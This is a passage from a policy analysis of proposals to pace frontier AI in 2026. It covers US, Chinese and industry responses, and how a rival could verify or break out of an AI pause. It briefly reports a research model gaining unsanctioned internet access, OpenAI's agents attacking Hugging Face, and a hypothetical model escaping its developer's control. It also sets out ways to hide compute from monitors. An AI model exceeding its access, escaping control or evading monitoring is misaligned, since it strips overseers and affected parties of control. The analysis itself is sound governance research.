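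None of the three named a rate of progress, a date or a way to measure either. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out that the industry had not agreed what "paced" research would mean. It could refer to the models' capabilities, the compute used to train them, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Without a definition, a company could sincerely support pacing and change nothing. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wanted the race to continue, but it was fair of him to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

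Eight days after the essay, OpenAI began another pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September, during this pause, that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that this remark undercut the industry's usual claim that it is trapped in a race. A company can indeed stop without waiting for its competitors, but this pause lasted only 11 days and did not keep OpenAI from launching new products, including a personal assistant, on 29 September. The pause was more like grounding an aircraft after an accident than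 like arms control, and OpenAI did not ask anyone to match it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken voluntary steps in this direction and hoped to formalise them over time. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it could not build AI safely.

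Amodei relies on competition to spread good practice. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down. After a few conversations like this, he claims, those companies become much more interested in the policy. This could plausibly spread practices that attract staff and cost little. It seems less likely to spread a slower pace of development, because a company that holds back its best model gives competitors a chance to win its customers.

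### Trump's answer

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was speaking on stage and put the call on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

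Trump gave his reasons most fully on 26 September, the day after a summit with Xi Jinping. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him on why he would not work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

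In 1958, Hans Bethe's panel saw an American lead as a reason to stop nuclear testing. Trump sees an American lead in AI as a reason to keep going, which makes sense if he expects the United States to stay ahead by racing, or expects China to cheat. If Chinese companies are catching up, a halt that both countries observed would benefit the United States more than China.

On 29 September Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called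 it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down, but by signing it Amodei's main American competitors joined the president in accepting one of his proposals in principle.

### Competition law, investors and voters

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a competitor do so, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

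On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever the merits of the case, a company that announced each conciliatory step and invited its rivals to respond, as Charles Osgood advised states to do, might be creating evidence for a lawsuit, a problem that governments do not have.

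A waiver would remove this difficulty, but it would also make it easier for large companies to collude over prices or products. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption and preferred official guidance on what the law already allows. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the administration could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Trump may therefore be able to obstruct a slowdown as well as refuse to organise one.

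The companies also need enormous sums of money. Anthropic was preparing to go public in September, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own offering, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was a sacrifice for employees and investors who hoped to sell their shares. But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors who buy at that price presumably expect rapid growth too.

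Public opinion pushes the other way. An October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Data centres had also become unpopular. Berkowitz described members of Congress pleading in September with the Speaker of the House to keep it in session so they could act on AI before the midterm elections. The Democrats won those elections in November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) listed the possible effect of their win on data centre construction among investors' worries.

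The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause advanced development. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That ban is close to one of the five elements in Amodei's second essay, so a left-wing congressman and the head of a leading AI company now want similar limits.

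In 1992 Congress forced George H. W. Bush to accept a halt in nuclear testing. The ban would lapse if another country tested, which answered the objection that the United States would be binding only itself. A law on AI could contain a similar clause, but a Chinese company's research programme would be a much less clear trigger than an underground nuclear explosion. Trump would also probably resist harder than Bush, whose government could manage without the testing programme. Voters who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast would not necessarily agree to let China move faster.

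### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government rejected a slowdown on 14 September, the same day as Trump. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" and said it would hamper "sound global AI governance".

Many people in China took the proposal as another attempt to hold their country back. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" from a company trying to keep a shrinking lead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate" its investment in AI. The suspicion predated the essay. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared losing its advantage, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls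 further.

Amodei had made this reading easy by calling for coordination with China while insisting, in the same campaign, that the United States keep refusing to sell it advanced chips. His position is consistent, since the restrictions protect the lead that he thinks makes a slowdown feasible. But from Beijing it looks like an offer in which both countries slow down and only the United States has free access to the best hardware. Kennedy also kept his defences in 1963, but he could offer to halt atmospheric nuclear tests. Amodei cannot offer China anything comparable, because he does not control American policy on chips.

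The Chinese government has its own safety concerns. Standing beside Trump on 24 September, Xi said AI must develop "always under human control". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, though the two countries had not even agreed on which models to test or how. Chen expected both governments to be interested in keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists who might attack banks or power grids. Scott Singer, who discussed the proposals with Leicht, expected Beijing's attitude to change if Chinese companies began to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

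Despite these concerns, China has commercial and diplomatic reasons not to slow down. Chinese developers have won users abroad by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked their attempts to defend themselves. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. A global slowdown would interrupt this effort and leave Chinese companies in second place. Strict testing rules might also favour a few rich American companies that can afford to comply.

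Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having the same change of heart as the American executives. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a Chinese executive would take a bigger personal risk by publicly questioning a national priority. Some senior Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed international warnings about losing control of AI. There is no public sign that Xi has decided a slower pace would serve China. If he did, he could probably impose it on Chinese companies more quickly than any American president could on OpenAI or Google, partly because he faces no midterm elections or antitrust lawsuits.

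### The Washington summit, September 2026

Trump and Xi had discussed AI at a summit in May. By July officials were planning to hold the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration before Xi's September visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Just before the visit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

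The two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times story, quotes the descriptions of the agreement that each government published. They are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI".

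Neither text limits what either country may build. Berkowitz notes that they also leave open what counts as an incident and what a government would have to disclose. For example, if an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, an American official might hesitate to report it, since Beijing could mistake the accident for a deliberate attack or learn something about an unreleased model. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

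Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hot line. But the hot line was one of several conciliatory steps in 1963, whereas Trump publicly ruled out a slowdown after this summit.

Roytburg observed that the private diplomacy was more cooperative than Trump's speeches. Secret talks also helped bring about exchanges in the 1960s, so public hostility does not rule out a later deal. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments had also declared how much AI mattered to their global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

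### Why the politics differ from 1991

George H. W. Bush had an easier task when he cut tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. Many of his commanders were glad to lose the weapons, and the government owned everything he proposed to destroy, so he didn't have to compensate shareholders or persuade a company's customers to wait. Weapons building had also reached a plateau in both superpowers, a condition that Bidgood and Revill consider favourable.

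Frontier AI's capabilities are still rising quickly, private companies own it, and investors expect huge profits from it. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint survived a six-period lag in detecting cheating when the payoff from cheating was 5. If that payoff is 20 and the other numbers stay the same, restraint survives a lag of one period but not two.

Fear of disaster can offset part of that temptation. Executives who say an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe are claiming, in effect, that the payoff from mutual racing is much lower than it looks. If that payoff is −10 instead of 1, restraint survives a five-period lag even with the larger prize. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would reject that number. The political argument over whether the risks are real therefore affects the chance of restraint about as much as any improvement in monitoring does.

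The number of companies also makes restraint harder. Leicht thought that if a single major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain as before. If five companies each had a 90% chance of keeping a pledge, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would keep it would be only 59%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because one company breaking the pledge would tempt the others to follow. A government could bind the companies by law, but Bush did not need Congress to pass a law when he acted in 1991.

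The calls of 2026 have an advantage that few weapons programmes offered, because they came from people building the technology. In 1961, Andrei Sakharov was the only one of Khrushchev's weapons scientists to object openly to new tests. In 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules, and more than a thousand employees asked for the means to slow down. They understand the technology better than the officials who would regulate it, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as ignorance.

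Self-interest does not explain why so many researchers signed calls to slow frontier AI, or why OpenAI interrupted its own training twice. It may well be one of the motives, though, because expensive tests and audits burden a small competitor more than a company worth a trillion dollars, and a slowdown would protect whoever is in front. Unlike Bush's generals, the executives can halt the work themselves without asking the president. OpenAI is the only company known to have done so in 2026, and never for longer than about two weeks.

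## Observability: could a rival see whether an AI limit is kept?

If the United States or China promised to slow frontier AI, the other would have to judge from outside whether it was keeping its word. Satellites, trade records, public announcements and spies are fairly good at finding large data centers, but much worse at showing what the chips inside are doing, which is what most proposed limits on AI concern.

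### Data centres, power and heat

Analysts often measure compute in H100s, after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Developers prefer to put them in one place because they exchange results constantly. At 10,000 H100s, such a site draws about 10 megawatts, as much as 8,000 American homes, and has to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the outward signs fade as a facility shrinks:

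| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Usually |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A rival may also learn about a large data centre before it opens, because construction takes months and leaves a trail of permits and company documents.

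Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought the largest would be difficult to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had them. It could then link several clusters through distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of a model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others.

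Electricity records can expose much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that 16 H100s and their cooling use as much power as 20 American homes, day and night. Few businesses have such steady demand. In a sample of 796 buildings with fairly high consumption, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their peak. Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut cannabis growers' theft of electricity by more than 80%.

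An operator can defeat this method by putting the chips behind the meter of a business that uses much more power. Parshall counted about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, that use enough power to hide 20,000 H100s. The method is also more useful to a government policing its own territory than to a foreign rival, which would have to get the local utilities to cooperate or hack them.

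### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count when they are made, because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms supply their specialised memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on hidden compute, and many of the missing chips probably belong to small firms with nothing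 to hide. But a million is 50 times the 20,000 H100s that Parshall calculated could complete a very large training run in two years.

Sales records appear after chips have been sold, and they miss smuggled chips. American export controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to conceal their purchases. Barnett points out that governments might stockpile chips before a limit took effect, or refuse to discuss the chips in military data centres. Even a complete sales record would show only who bought the chips, not where they are or what they are used for.

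### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model, run a researcher's experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from orbit in each case.

A power meter is more revealing. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, which gives the site's power use a distinctive rhythm. Parshall found that this rhythm can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), even when measured some way up the grid. An operator might be able to disguise the rhythm by giving the chips filler work during pauses in the calculation.

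Even a perfect meter would miss research done by AI agents. Agents that write code and design experiments are already trained models in use, so their meter readings would look much like those of a customer service chatbot. Barnett warns that agents good enough to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone.

### Methods, models and people

Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less compute, is even harder to observe. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could match today's models in two years with a ninth of the compute, without building anything a satellite could photograph. Rivals can learn about a new method from published research only if its inventors share it, so they can't tell whether a developer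 that stops publishing has also stopped the work.

Public releases are better evidence because anyone can test the model. Epoch AI used such tests to estimate that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. But these comparisons cover only released models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before releasing GPT-4, so a rival that relied on releases would have learned of the model's capabilities at least six months late.

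The gap may now be wider. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. There is no reliable public measurement of the difference, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. It may also become normal to keep the best models private. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave interviewers a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release. Companies can use these models to build their successors. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, decisions that no outsider can examine therefore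 affect how quickly later public systems advance.

A rival could learn something from staff movements. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that gathered many of them into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence from conferences and company offices, and a rival might notice within months. The rival would learn much less if a company quietly reassigned its existing staff or if AI agents took over the work.

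An outside state could learn directly about an unreleased model or a secret method only through spies, intercepted messages, hacking or whistleblowers, and nobody can predict when these will succeed. The convention banning biological weapons had been in force for about 14 years before a defector described the Soviet programme to the West. A government may also withhold what it learns for fear of exposing its source, which gives other countries little reason to believe its claims.

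### Four limits compared

These weaknesses affect possible AI limits very differently:

| Limit | What a rival could see unaided | What it would probably miss | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new releases | Any public release, within days | Continued training and private use | Good |
| Cap on the largest training run | New data centres big enough to break the cap | A forbidden run in an existing data centre, or across many small ones | Fair if the cap is high, poor if it is low |
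| Cap on compute for AI research | Roughly how much compute a company has | How much of it goes to research | Poor |
| Ban on automated AI research | Almost nothing | Whether people or AI agents did the work | Very poor |

A halt to releases is the easiest limit to check, but it restrains developers the least. Like the American pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, it covers only the visible part of the activity, so developers could keep training new models and using them internally. A halt would also deprive rivals of their best evidence about each other's progress.

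A cap on training runs addresses development more directly, but how easily a rival could check it depends on its level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, working at 40% of that speed, would break the cap in about seven hours. A satellite could show that the data centre existed, but not what it computed in those hours. At a cap of 10²⁷ operations, the same site would need almost ten months, which gives a rival far more time to notice the run. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and would place all large groups of chips under inspection.

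To check a cap on research compute, a rival would need to know how a company divides its chips between research and customers. A cap on total compute would be easier to check, because outsiders can estimate the number of chips, but it would also restrict the services whose revenue pays for the chips.

The ban on automated research would be hardest to check because even people inside a company struggle to measure such work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Scher and colleagues would enforce limits on research partly through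 interviews and whistleblowers, methods that suit human researchers better than AI agents.

### How a state could prove its own compliance

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a study for the UN disarmament institute, proposes rules for demonstrative verification, in which a state volunteers the evidence. Under these rules, the state would make a clear commitment, publish a fixed procedure for proving compliance, and rely on tools open to everyone, especially commercial satellites. A guided tour is less convincing because the host decides what visitors see.

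The main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a coded version of each entry. The codes don't reveal the entries, but if the state later changed an entry, it would no longer match its code. Every six months a random number, perhaps from a public lottery, selects one entry. The state then has a day to reveal which silo it is and display the empty silo to satellites.

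Suppose the state really has 150 missiles. At least 50 of the 200 silos on its list must then hold missiles, so each check has a 25% chance of exposing the lie. Four checks over two years would raise the chance to 68%. The state could empty the extra silos before each check and refill them afterwards, but this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

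Satellite snapshots can verify missile limits because removing a missile takes hours. A data centre operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds and restart it after the satellite has passed. A snapshot therefore proves very little about whether an AI limit is being kept, and a state would need to provide a continuous record.

A state could start by declaring its data centres and the number of chips in each. Rivals could compare the list with satellite images, suppliers' records and news reports, all of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests as ways to find undeclared sites. A large facility missing from the list would be suspicious. But rivals could not reliably tell from the declaration how the state used the chips. Only a complete shutdown might be visible from outside, because the cooling would stop too, but a shutdown would also cut off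 ordinary customers.

Chip-based attestation is meant to fill this gap. The chips would produce tamper-resistant records of their work, and cryptography would let a developer prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model. The developer could also save coded snapshots during training, and a checker could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to confirm that the results match the snapshots. These methods work only on chips the checker knows about, and older chips may lack the necessary security features. Each government would also have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed or altered. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls it "conjecture" whether such monitoring could satisfy a rival state without giving away secrets.

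### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors Amodei called for, are the only one of these three forms that frontier developers are known to have used to prove their own conduct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could examine that information and publish their conclusions.

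Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

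Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, a broader power than the October terms describe. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible commercial reason, but the redactions mean that Beijing would have to accept the conclusions largely on trust.

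The access was still valuable. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. An outsider with only the public statement could easily have imagined a much slower pace.

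Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. In November 2026 it went further and announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if the assessors found that OpenAI had broken a limit.

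Evaluators can also examine several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Regular evaluations like this could give outsiders some information about what companies have built but not released, at least for companies that volunteer.

Some American critics already doubt METR's independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to step aside, though the ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

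Beijing would have stronger grounds for doubt. American companies chose these evaluators, who can't report on a secret government project elsewhere. Still, deceiving the evaluators for long would require many employees to keep quiet, in a country where AI researchers often speak to reporters. Patton and Podvig make a similar point about naval nuclear weapons. Outsiders are certain that the United States removed them from its surface ships, because its military planning and purchasing are open, but they are less sure about Russia. The evaluators' reports would therefore be somewhat useful to China. Washington would find it harder to believe equivalent reports from evaluators chosen by Chinese companies.

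Letting each side nominate some of the other's evaluators would be an improvement. But a Chinese specialist with staff-like access at OpenAI would see how the company trains its models, and American officials would presumably regard that as espionage.

### Proof of compliance and the loss of secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, think arms control is rare partly because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would catch serious cheating without revealing too much, and for some technologies no such level exists.

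The trade-off is unusually severe for AI. Daley notes that someone checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres support national security work. Training methods are an even greater problem. Counting missiles doesn't teach an inspector how to build better ones, but an inspector who sees a more efficient training method could take it home, and the leading country might lose its advantage.

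One reply is to design checks that reveal only a single fact. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls "filterability". The inspected side should be able to confirm exactly what information the checker collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have demonstrated ways to limit disclosure in a few narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile state.

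Another reply is that better sensors and software reduce the need for inspectors. Daley accepts this but warns that the same tools can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with power data and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with more capable AI. A government that fears this might share less, which would make its rival more uncertain and lead the rival to demand more access.

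Governments can also decide to live with more doubt. In a history of nuclear verification that Daley draws on, Nancy Gallagher found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards for verification, but politicians choose among them. Accepting this doubt is probably the most realistic response for a pledge without inspections, unless secret AI research could produce a lasting lead.

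### Between nuclear tests and biological laboratories

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute such differences to how easily a weapon can be distinguished from civilian equipment and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while biological equipment looks civilian and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. Daley places frontier compute between the two.

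Some parts of frontier AI development are easier for a rival to observe than others. A new 100-megawatt data centre is about as conspicuous as a missile field. A large training run inside it is harder to identify than a nuclear explosion, because no instrument detects it from a distance the way seismometers detect a nuclear test. Research on better methods and work done by unreleased models are much more like biological weapons research, in that the equipment has innocent uses, the important results are small enough to copy, and a visitor may see nothing wrong.

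Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A rival might therefore confirm the size of a training run and still misjudge how dangerous the resulting model is.

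## Reversibility: how fast could a rival break out of an AI pause?

A state that pauses frontier AI development can usually restart within days. The United States took much longer to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did so in 1961, waiting until the following spring, but the Soviet head start did it no lasting harm. A state that restarted AI development would be much less certain to recover the ground it had lost to a rival that cheated.

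### Cheap steps and costly ones

A pledge that is easy to undo is safer for the state making it but less convincing to the rival. Bidgood and Revill count flexibility as a weakness of unilateral measures as well as a strength, because a sudden reversal can be destabilising. They add that the Reagan administration distrusted test moratoria partly because they were so easy to reverse. Bush's 1991 cuts included steps that could be quickly reversed, such as taking bombers off alert, and permanent ones, such as destroying artillery shells.

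Possible AI steps differ in the same way:

| Step | Time needed to reverse it | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Minutes to days, from a saved copy | The chips, data and staff all stay in place |
| Give all compute to customers | Days | Developers can prepare the next training run meanwhile |
| Withhold a finished model | Almost none | The developer can still use it internally |
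| Delete a trained model | Probably months of retraining | A copy may survive |
| Not build a data centre | Four months to a year or more | Another site may be under construction elsewhere |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *How to pace the US frontier* that the simplest way to pause is to use all compute to serve customers, and that companies would keep earning money. But they could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A country could keep its pledge and still be ready to advance quickly when the pause ended, much as the Soviet Union prepared its test sites before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

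Not building a data centre is the most persuasive item in the table, because it is expensive and satellites can check it, but it is also the riskiest. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Deleting a model is costly too, but Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, in which case the deletion would have little value as a signal.

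Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind. Finding chips that have spread to unknown owners would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. On this view, a government that pauses too early can correct its mistake more easily than one that pauses too late. That is a good argument for caution, but caution does not protect a government from a rival that keeps developing AI.

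### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models how long a state would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. It starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed.

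Compute doubles every six months. A country's research speed depends on how much compute it devotes to research and how capable its models already are:

leader's speed = productivity of its models × √(research compute)

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute each year doubles research speed each year. Better models are also better research assistants, and their productivity rises tenfold over the 18 months. Progress therefore accelerates, and the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway but only three more to cover the rest.

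The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + d × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan sets d, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, at 10.6%.

A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows what happens when the leader stops. Suppose the leader has been advancing one unit a month and is six units ahead. The follower has been keeping pace, gaining 0.8 units a month from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. Six months later the follower is still 1.9 units behind and its speed has fallen to 0.45. By the end it is relying almost entirely on its own slow research. With G for the initial gap and a for the speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time is:

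ln(1 + d × G / a) / d

In the example d is 0.8/6, or 0.133, which gives ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion to match it. The share was 81% in the full model. In the simpler version, it was 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind. Nobody has measured the real share directly.

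When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same but their compute keeps growing. After two years each has 16 times as much compute, so a follower that starts cheating then can do its own research four times as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half, from 12 months to 5.74, rather than by three-quarters.

If countries also stopped adding compute, the response window would not shrink for this reason. That strengthens the case for including new data centres in a pause, although better algorithms could still shorten the window.

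### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks when both governments would prefer a monitored pause to a race. In the repeated-game notation used earlier, his example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint (R), 3.2 for successful cheating (T), 1.0 for mutual racing (P) and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances (S).

He builds these payoffs from assumptions about what governments value. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless one side breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

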